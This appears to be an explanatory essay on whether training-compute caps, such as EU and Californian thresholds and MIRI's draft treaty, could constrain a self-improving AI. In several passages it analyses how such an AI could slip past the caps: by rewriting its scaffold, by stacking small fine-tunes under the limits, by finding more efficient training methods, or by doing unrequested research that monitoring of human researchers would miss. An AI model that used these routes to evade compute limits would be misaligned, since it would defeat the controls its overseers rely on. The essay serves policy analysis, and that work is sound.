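# Can limiting training compute stop a self-modifying AI from deploying its own improvements?

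## What a self-modifying AI can change and what each change costs in compute

In recursive self-improvement, each improved AI system helps make the next improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s, and AI companies now routinely carry out parts of the process. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that by May of that year Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. No AI yet designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says current trends lead to such a system if they continue long enough, "given enough compute".

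Compute is the arithmetic that computers carry out, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. AI systems need enormous amounts of compute, especially for training, which sets a system's internal numbers. Some laws already impose requirements on models whose training took more than a certain number of FLOP, and a stricter rule could forbid training beyond such a limit. Would such a rule stop an AI from deploying its own improvements?

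Suppose a language model has designed a better version of itself and saved the design as a set of files: a description of a new network, a recipe for training it, and perhaps new software to run around it. Writing these files does not change the model. The software takes effect as soon as a computer loads it, but the new network will not exist until a data centre has spent months training it. The effect of a compute limit therefore depends on how much of the improvement comes from the new network and how much from the software.

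### Code and weights

Early writers on self-improvement had computer programs in mind. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in full in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, 2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky later coined the term "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human involvement, improving over many rounds from minimal intelligence to the human level or beyond. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that the proposal was recursive because each change was meant to increase the system's capacity to make further changes, as well as its performance at some task.

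Jürgen Schmidhuber defined the strictest version of the idea in *Gödel Machines* in 2003. His machine starts with a program that searches for proofs. Axioms describe the machine's hardware, its goal and all of its starting code, including the proof searcher. As soon as the searcher proves that a rewrite of the code would be useful, the machine makes the change. The proof must also establish that continuing to search for a different rewrite would not be better, so Schmidhuber called every accepted change globally optimal. Zhang and colleagues observe that working systems have dropped the proofs and judge their changes by statistical estimates or benchmark scores.

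The abilities of a seed AI or a Gödel machine come from its code. Once better code exists, the machine only has to start running it. A limit on training compute would not restrict such a machine, because it does no training.

A large language model runs on a fairly short program that multiplies and adds very long lists of numbers, called weights or parameters, and most of what the model can do depends on the values of those numbers. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* fits the network, the procedure that adjusts its weights, and the loops that train and run it into 200 lines of plain Python. "Everything else is just efficiency," he writes. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) says that 200 lines may be an oversimplification, and the software that spreads a training run over thousands of chips is far longer. But either program produces gibberish with random weights and answers questions with trained weights,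 even though its code is the same in both cases.

An example model might have 10^11 active parameters and be trained on about 1.7 × 10^13 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Active parameters are the parameters, or weights, that the model uses to process each token, since some designs use only a fraction of their weights at a time. The model learns its weights in training rather than having programmers write them, and the active ones alone take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each.

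Someone who edits the program can change the layout of the network. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this affects the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. After a correction for small differences in size, a network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a network with 48 narrower ones. By the paper's formula, a model with about 1.5 times as many parameters would make up that 3%. Ten times the training compute, spent in the best way, cut the loss by about 11%. Within the Transformer, the only architecture these results cover, changing the layout is therefore a weak substitute for more training. The results don't show how much compute a better training method might save.

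Could an AI skip the training and write better weights directly? Two experiments from November 2026 suggest that it can, within narrow bounds.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python session. The session blocked gradients, which ordinary training uses to decide how to adjust each weight. Each session allowed 20 batches of test runs. In the eight sessions that produced the best results, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session behind the largest gains took a few hours on one GPU.

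That edit raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. In another session, with a tighter length limit, 80.5% of the original model's answers hit the limit, but 96% of those it completed were correct. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from letting the model finish reasoning it could already do. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Smaller models from the same family failed outright. The one with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

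Zhang and Li (2026) let gains accumulate across generations in *Recursive Self-Editing*. In each generation, their 27-billion-parameter model wrote programs that constructed eight candidate changes to its weights, all of them small. The researchers' software scored each candidate on 500 problems hidden from the model and merged the best one, and the edited model then wrote the next eight. The five generations added 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 percentage points on the hidden problems. On a separate test set not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or about seven more correct answers per 500 problems. The gains did not accelerate, but five generations are too few to tell whether they would die out. Large gains in a language model's ability still come from training.

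### What the system can change

An AI with access to its own files and to some computers can work on five things:

- its scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, which comprises prompts, tools, memory and the rules by which copies work together;
- the amount of thinking it does, measured in the tokens it generates before it answers;
- its existing weights, through post-training, which means fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning from the success and failure of its own attempts;
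- the training method, for instance a procedure that reaches the same loss with less compute;
- a new model from scratch, beginning with pretraining, in which a network with random weights learns to predict a very large body of text and code.

The scaffold is the easiest of these to change because it is text that a language model can read and edit, and agents that rewrite their own scaffolds already exist. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, orders improvements made in deployment by how long they last: a revised answer disappears when the task ends, weights adapted during use last for a session, and changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely.

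The same survey distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external standard, such as a set of problems with known answers, and tends to converge. Open-ended recursive self-improvement changes both the system and the criteria or machinery by which it improves. It has no fixed external standard, and nothing in principle makes it converge. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study the bounded kind. Both weight-editing experiments are also bounded, since they used mathematics problems with known answers to decide which edits to keep.

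People who worry about runaway progress are worried about open-ended improvement, and it is disputed whether an AI can achieve that by changing only its scaffold, the code around the model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats a self-improving system as a model's frozen weights plus changeable code, and argues that the weights set a ceiling on improvement. Unbounded improvement would require raising that ceiling by modifying the weights or architecture, along with tests that get harder as the system improves. This suggests that a limit on training could help, but the paper also warns that frozen weights are not sufficient evidence that a system will level off. Changes to the code may keep widening the range of things the system can reach, and the ceiling may be a long way up.

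Any improvement goes through up to four stages. The system has to find it, test it, train it into the weights, and run the result. Changes to the scaffold don't require training. For a new model, training uses most of the compute.

Finding and testing an improvement can take little compute when the problem is small and the score is clear. Anthropic gave agents built on Claude an open question in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of compute, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of it in about a week. But the method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and testing whether an idea works at full size may require an experiment close to full size. In *Will AI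 R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) name two things that might slow the process, the compute that experiments need and the months that training from scratch takes, but they think both have workarounds.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) separates improvements that take effect at once from those that have to wait for a new training run, which it puts at about three months for a leading model. Better prompts, better use of tools and quantization (storing the weights with less precision so that the model takes less compute to run) take effect at once, and fine-tuning perhaps does too. Its toy model assumes that AI does all AI research and that the efficiency of algorithms at first doubles about every month. In the model, progress runs away after about 5 months if every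 improvement applies immediately, and after about 16 months if improvements have to go through training. Forethought presents these figures as rough, and they assume that nobody restricts compute. A cap on training compute would block, rather than delay, any improvement that needs a larger run than the cap allows.

### Two rules for counting compute

Two rules of thumb give estimates of the compute these stages use. Both appear in Kaplan and colleagues. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains where the factors in the rules come from.

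To process one token, the program takes each active parameter, multiplies it by some value and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so for a model with N active parameters:

running compute ≈ 2 × N FLOP per token

Training begins with the same calculation, the forward pass. A backward pass follows, which works out how the error depends on every weight and on every intermediate value in the network. Each of these two calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 operations per parameter to the first 2. For D training tokens:

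training compute ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP

The factor of 6 has held up well. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, still uses the same accounting. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training published models, puts the factor between 5 and 8 depending on the architecture. An error of that size does not affect any comparison below.

For the example model, pretraining takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 10^9 tokens, a sizeable collection of examples, takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The compute for one pretraining run is enough for about 17,000 such fine-tunes.

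Running the model takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The compute used for training could generate about 5 × 10^13 tokens, three times as many as the model was trained on. A single copy producing 10 tokens a second would need roughly 160,000 years to generate them. If the training run lasted three months, the same computers working at the same intensity could then run about 640,000 copies at that speed. Anyone with the hardware to train a model at this scale can therefore also run a very large number of copies to work on improving it.

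The table applies the two rules to each kind of change. The token counts for the scaffold and for longer thinking are round assumptions.

| Change to the example model | Tokens involved | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a new scaffold | 10^6 | 2 × 10^17 | 0.000002% |
| Test the scaffold on 1,000 long tasks | 10^8 | 2 × 10^19 | 0.0002% |
| Think longer, per answer | 10^4 extra | 2 × 10^15 | 0.00000002% |
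| Fine-tune | 10^9 | 6 × 10^20 | 0.006% |
| Pretrain a new model of the same size | 1.7 × 10^13 | 10^25 | 100% |
| Pretrain a model with twice the parameters on twice the tokens | 3.4 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^25 | 400% |

Longer thinking adds a little compute to every answer, and after five billion answers the extra thinking has used as much compute as the pretraining run. A better scaffold or a better set of weights requires compute up front, but often no extra compute per answer.

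The table has no row for a new training method because the method does nothing until a training run uses it. It then affects the bottom two rows. If it halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, training a model as good as the example takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer can instead use the full 10^25 FLOP and get a better model.

Weight edits of the kind that Zhang and Li studied take little compute. Each generation of their method graded at most about 22,000 answers, none longer than 16,384 tokens. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP per generation, or 10^20 for all five, which is a thousandth of a percent of the example's pretraining run. Nearly all of this compute was used to run the model. Under a rule that counted only gradient-based training, the edits would count as zero, even though they changed the weights. Counting every operation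 used to set the weights would include the edits, but the total would be far below a limit designed for pretraining.

### What the rules leave out

The rule for the compute needed to run a model leaves out attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute per token as the text grows longer. In the fuller formula from Kaplan and colleagues, it adds a fraction n / (12d) to the compute for a forward pass, where n is the length of the text in tokens and d is the width of the network. If the example model has a width of 10,000, which implies about 83 layers, attention adds roughly 7% for a text of 8,000 tokens and doubles the total for one of 120,000.

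Leaving out attention makes little difference for pretraining on texts of moderate length. The GPT-3 paper did so because attention typically made up less than 10% of the total compute for the models it covered. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that this share falls as models grow. If their proportions stay fixed, the share is inversely proportional to the cube root of the parameter count, so a model a thousand times larger has a tenth of the overhead at the same text length. But for an AI agent that works through long documents and logs, 2N per token can understate the compute needed to run it by half or more. Some newer models, including the one that Fan and colleagues used, replace part of the attention with a linear variant whose compute per token does not grow with text length.

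Compute is easy to underestimate for fine-tuning methods that train a small set of added weights, called adapters, and freeze the rest. *Hugging Carbon* points out that every token still has to pass through the frozen weights, so counting only the added weights leaves out almost all of the compute. These methods mainly skip calculating how the error depends on each frozen weight, which is about 2 of the 6 operations per parameter, so they still use roughly two thirds of the compute needed to train all the weights.

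Both rules also omit memory. A model that activates only some of its weights for each token does less arithmetic, but the computer must still hold all of them in memory. Generating text also requires reading the active weights from memory for every new token. Suppose a machine can read 4 terabytes a second and perform 10^15 operations a second. Reading the example's 200 gigabytes takes a twentieth of a second, enough time for 5 × 10^13 operations, but a single token needs only 2 × 10^11. With one user, more than 99% of the machine's arithmetic capacity is idle. Operators reduce this waste by processing many requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves them all, but they rarely use as much of the arithmetic capacity as a training run does. The figure of 640,000 copies is therefore optimistic. Idle chips still use up time, electricity and money, none of which a limit expressed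 in FLOP measures.

Corrections like these can change an estimate by a factor of two, and in bad cases can change estimates of the compute needed to run a model by a factor of ten or more. Pretraining the example model takes more than 10,000 times the compute of the fine-tune, and an even larger multiple of the compute needed to rewrite a scaffold. These estimates suggest that a limit on training compute near 10^25 FLOP would strongly constrain an AI that has to train a larger successor, but barely constrain one that rewrites its scaffold or thinks for longer. The limit's effect on fine-tuning and better training methods would fall somewhere in between, depending on how much ability they can add without exceeding it.

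## Choosing what to limit and where to set the limit

A regulator has to decide what a compute limit applies to before choosing a number. "Compute" can mean the operations in one training run, the total a company uses in a year, or the capacity of a data centre. A self-improving AI could run short of one of these and still have plenty of another.

### What a rule can restrict

A rule could restrict at least five things:

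- one pretraining run, by counting the FLOP that go into a new model;
- post-training, by counting the FLOP that go into changing an existing model;
- a developer's total compute, including its experiments and the copies it runs for customers;
- the size of a cluster, which is a group of chips connected closely enough to work on one job;
- the supply of chips, through controls on factories and sales.

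A limit on a training run caps the total number of operations, however long the run takes. A limit on cluster size caps operations per second, so it slows a large run without capping the total. The table shows how much each kind of limit affects the four stages of an improvement.

| What the rule limits | Finding it | Testing it | Training it in | Running the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | No effect | Blocks only very large tests | Blocks large new models | No effect |
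| Post-training | No effect | Blocks tests that need heavy retraining | Blocks large changes to existing models | No effect |
| A developer's total compute | Restricts | Restricts | Restricts | Restricts |
| Size of a cluster | Little effect | Slows large tests | Slows large runs | Little effect, since copies can run on separate clusters |
| Supply of chips | Restricts, after some years | Restricts, after some years | Restricts, after some years | Restricts, after some years |

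A cap on single runs doesn't restrict most of the world's AI compute. To forecast the number of AI models, Kumar and Manning (2025) assumed in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 40% of AI compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest goes to running models and to research experiments. A developer that hits the cap can move its idle chips to those uses, so the cap might even speed up the search for improvements.

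Capping a developer's total compute would close that gap, but only for the developers it covers. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, although it expects their share to rise. Limits on chip supply apply to every user, but they work slowly because people keep using the chips they already own.

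### Thresholds in existing law

Existing laws on training compute set thresholds. A threshold is an amount of compute above which certain duties apply, whereas a cap is an amount that nobody may exceed.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The example model's training compute is close to this threshold.

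Two federal rules in the United States set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but neither is still in force. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of models above the threshold to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, used the same threshold for export controls on models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, still uses the 10^26 threshold. It requires developers of models above it to publish information about their safety measures and report critical safety incidents to the state.

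Both the European and the Californian rules count compute used after pretraining. A recital of the AI Act includes compute used before release for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, and SB 53 includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An AI that improved its own weights through many rounds of post-training would therefore add to its model's total. But exceeding the threshold only triggers duties, and a developer that fulfils them can let its AI train a successor with 10^27 FLOP.

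### Compute as a filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the first full case for counting training operations when the concern is what a model can do. Models trained with more compute tend to predict text better, and models that predict text better tend to have greater abilities, including dangerous ones. Compute is also easy to calculate. An Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip working at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20. Multiplying that by the number of chips gives the total for a week-long run.

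A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can test the model. The company that rents out the chips can check the estimate without seeing the model or its data. Because the cost of compute rises in proportion to the amount used, a high threshold exempts small developers and applies to the few that can afford very large runs.

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter. Because a compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, they want models above it to be evaluated and the developer's obligations to depend on the results. They accept precautionary measures based on compute alone if regulators can lift those measures once they prove unnecessary.

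Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, had argued earlier in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds may soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited role of thresholds in actual regulation. Their reply is a good defence of using a threshold as a filter, because later evaluations can correct the filter's mistakes. It is a much weaker defence of a cap, because nobody evaluates the models that the cap prevents, and a dangerous model below the cap is allowed without further review.

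Heim and Koessler also argue that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent, because less compute means a weaker model for a given method. They recognize that methods improve over time, but regard this as gradual technical progress rather than deliberate evasion. That distinction doesn't hold for an AI whose task is to find better training methods under a compute cap, because the same work would both improve the methods and evade the cap.

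They disagree with the EU about post-training. They think regulators should count only pretraining, because scaling laws describe pretraining, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total (up to about 14% in the largest typical case they found), and regulators would otherwise have to measure again after every fine-tune. For a self-modifying system, these are reasons to count post-training separately, since the system could fine-tune itself many times and a rule that ignored small changes would not count any of them.

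The claim that thresholds affect few firms is also weakening. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26. Kumar and Manning projected future numbers by assuming that the compute available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year and that developers keep dividing their training compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

| Line | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
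|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast's database covers only notable models, which lowers the counts, especially for models far smaller than the largest. A relative threshold would cover a steadier number of models each year. In the median forecast, a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year.

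Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it makes sense for a regulator with limited staff who wants to watch the leading models. But a cap meant to hold ability below a fixed level has to be lowered over time, since better methods get more ability out of the same compute.

### Most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP

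Until recently, outsiders could only guess how much compute the leading American developers used. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less.

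*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. The claim covers only "most" models, and in a reply on the same page, Vladimir Nesov suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, and probably Opus 5.5 too.

A threshold at 10^26 FLOP would therefore miss most of the year's models from one of the leading developers. In IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish accepts that a rule based on 10^26 alone can overlook capable models. He says Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes its training is more efficient. He also wants regulators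 to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

The disclosure weakens the case for a cap at 10^26 even more than the case for a threshold there, because such a cap would have allowed most of these models, including some that advanced the frontier. The disclosure also casts some doubt on the forecasts above, which depend on public estimates of training compute. McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated how much Anthropic uses. If estimates for other developers are also too high, fewer models than forecast will cross each line, and those below it will be more capable than expected for their compute.

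Smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models, which would weaken international agreements that rely on monitoring large ones. How soon depends on where an agreement draws the line between large and small. A run of 10^26 FLOP still needs tens of thousands of current chips to finish in a few months.

### The caps in MIRI's proposed agreement

The most detailed proposal for real caps comes from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty is meant to delay AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

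The draft sets three lines:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may carry out a post-training run above 10^23 FLOP.
- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must declare it in advance, hand over the code for review and give inspectors supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

Developers need no approval for training below 10^22 FLOP. The treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions to these rules for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considers safe.

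The 10^24 FLOP cap is below the training compute of several models already released. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the cap below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 methods, leaving some room for better methods. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below what already exists.

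The lower cap on post-training deals with models from before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had published the weights. A treaty could not stop people from running those models, but it could stop them from making large changes to them. The draft therefore counts any further training of an older model as post-training.

Suppose the example model existed when the treaty took effect. Pretraining a replacement of the same size would take ten times the permitted compute, and pretraining the successor with twice the parameters and twice the tokens would take forty times. At the example's ratio of tokens to parameters, the largest legal new model would have about 32 billion active parameters and train on 5.4 trillion tokens. The example model itself could receive up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training in one run, which is 1%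 of its pretraining compute but enough for about 170 fine-tunes of the size in the earlier table. One such fine-tune would need no approval, so it would matter a great deal how inspectors add up successive small runs.

The definition of a training run covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, whether by gradients or by other kinds of search, so it would include weight edits like those Zhang and Li studied. All five generations of their edits took at most about 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the amount that requires approval.

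None of the three thresholds counts the compute used to run a model. Scher and colleagues say this is enough only if the world stops advancing AI before models can substantially automate AI development. After that, they say, governments would also have to control how people run models. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement now looks doubtful, given the coding and research that Claude already does at Anthropic.

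### Translating FLOP into chips and days

A limit in FLOP says little about who could break it until someone converts it into hardware. The conversion is:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 × 10^12 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. If a training program uses 40% of that capacity, a single server with eight of these chips performs about 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, the server would reach 10^22 FLOP in 3.2 million seconds, or about 37 days, and 10^24 FLOP in about ten years.

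| Total training compute | Time on eight H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 37 days | 4 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1 year | 33 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10 years | 325 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 100 years | 3,250 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 years | 32,500 |

Eight chips could therefore do the example fine-tune of 6 × 10^20 FLOP in a little over two days, if the job fits in their memory. Pretraining a competitive model on them would take too long to be useful.

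The draft treaty relies on this gap. It requires owners to keep any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to declare anything. The treaty would also track newly made chips and could limit how many the world's factories produce each year. It combines limits on training runs, clusters and chip supply, but does not cap a developer's total compute.

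Scher and colleagues assume a more capable undeclared cluster, which uses all 16 chips, an 8-bit format that doubles the speed, and half of its capacity for training. It would be five times as fast as the eight-chip server, taking 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The 8-bit format does not reduce the official total, because the draft counts every operation in full.

At that speed the cluster would reach the post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Limiting cluster size helps enforce the 10^24 cap fairly well, since reaching it would take two years, a long time in AI development, but it does little to enforce the post-training cap. The draft also restricts undeclared clusters to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, which helps somewhat because conventional fine-tuning of all the example's weights, at roughly 16 bytes per weight, would need at least 1,600. Adapters would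 need far less. Scher and colleagues say the treaty's technical body might have to lower the threshold to eight chips, although smaller clusters are harder to find.

### Why the agreement also restricts research

With a training method ten times as efficient, developers could train a model as good as the example and stay under the 10^24 cap. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as well as compute. They argue that ability comes from both, so if only one is limited, developers can keep advancing through the other.

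The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many scattered computers, better AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. A division of the treaty's technical body would class each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled, and governments would monitor the controlled activities. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

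Scher and colleagues give three reasons for going this far. First, the compute needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Second, progress can be sudden. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, and another such advance might come without warning. Third, some approach other than deep learning might need far less compute than any cap allows.

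Even an approved run may use only techniques on an official list if it exceeds 10^22 FLOP. If an AI invented a new training method, its developer could not legally use it in a run above that size until the technical body had added it to the list. In the example's proportions, a run of 10^22 FLOP yields a model with only about 3 billion active parameters, so any undeclared trial would have to be small.

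It is less clear how the research rules would apply to scaffolds. The draft's list of methods used to create frontier models leaves out those that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. But the commentary on the research ban includes the algorithms that developers use to run models. Research on better ways to organise many copies of a model could therefore be either allowed or banned.

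Enforcement depends largely on monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only a few thousand researchers work at the top AI companies, and that perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, check where they work and protect whistleblowers. These methods would not reveal research that an AI did without being asked, although auditors inside an organisation might notice it.

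### Objections to caps this low

A 10^24 cap would rule out new general-purpose models on the scale of those that millions of people already use, along with whatever medical or scientific advances larger ones would bring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of beneficial abilities and the harm to industry and financial markets, but note that people could keep using existing models, and that the exceptions and the freedom to do applied research would preserve some of the benefits. They think avoiding even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies the remaining losses. This argument will persuade only those who think the risk is roughly that high and that the treaty would substantially reduce it.

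Scher and colleagues object to setting a high cap now and lowering it when danger appears, because developers cannot reliably tell in advance when a model will become dangerous. Governments can raise a cap that is too low, but if the cap is too high, someone may publish the weights of a dangerous model before anyone notices, and a later cap on training would not remove that model from circulation.

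They concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to such a treaty. If the United States halted alone, the leading Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think leaders who understood the danger would act, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as support grows. This plan shows how governments could move from small steps to the full treaty, but it gives little reason to expect that they will.

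Other critics might think the treaty too permissive. It lets the chips remain, so a country that withdrew could quickly start a large training run. It also assumes that more capable models will keep requiring large training runs, and Scher and colleagues say that models that improve by thinking longer may already be changing this. In late 2025 they expected the agreement to be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but warned that delay could make it less effective.

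## Checking the limit against improvements made while the model runs

A cap on training compute still lets people run existing models, so an AI can improve itself without changing its weights. It can rewrite its scaffold or use more inference compute, the compute used to run a trained model.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a change to its code was useful before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system edits its own code and then measures how many programming tasks the new version can solve.

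It began as a simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then went through 80 rounds, each of which produced one new agent:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first holds only the original.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
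3. The parent makes the improvement in a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The software tests the child on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. The strongest children get another 140.
5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent is partly random. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to a weight that depends on a, the share of tasks it solves, and n, the number of working children it already has:

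weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent with no children has a weight of 0.5 if it solves half the tasks and about 0.047 if it solves a fifth. After ten children, the better agent's weight falls to about 0.045, so the system is about as likely to choose the weaker one. This keeps the search from getting stuck on an early success. The line of edits that led to the best final agent included two that lowered the score.

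The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, such as one that replaces a single passage instead of a whole file. They had also started to make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best.

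The SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the money probably went on testing. A test on 60 tasks cost about $350, and about half of the 80 children reached that test, for a total of roughly $14,000.

At an assumed round average price of $1 per million tokens, $22,000 pays for 2.2 × 10^10 tokens. Processing them with the example model would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.04% of its pretraining compute. At the same price, each test task used almost 6 million tokens, far more than the 100,000 assumed in the first table, so serious testing of a scaffold takes more compute than that table suggests. The amount is still far too small for a training cap to matter, and it would count as zero under a rule that covers only training.

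### Where the gain came from

The agents could not change the model's weights, the tests, the rule for choosing parents or how the archive worked. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that also rewrite the script that trains their model, which is the step where a training cap would apply. They left this out because training takes so much compute.

They also tested two versions of the system with parts removed. In one, the original agent made all the edits, and the best score was 39.0%. In the other, which had no archive, the best score was 23.0%. About 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench therefore did not depend on self-improvement in the strict sense of better agents making better edits. The remaining 11 points are uncertain because the full system cost more than twice as much to run as either of these versions.

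Some of the gain also came from using more compute per task. The higher-scoring agents generally cost more to run than the original, although some expensive agents scored lower than cheaper ones.

The improved scaffold still helped when the researchers changed the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the original scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5%. The newer weights raised the score a lot, but only in the improved scaffold. The effect was much weaker on Polyglot, where the scaffold evolved with o3-mini added just over one point for each of two Claude models. Still, work on scaffolds during a pause in training could make the next model more capable as soon as the pause ended.

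### Earlier and later systems

One experiment suggests that a model has to be fairly good before it can improve its own scaffold. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short "improver" program that takes another program, prompts a language model for better versions and returns the one that scores highest. They then ran the improver on its own code.

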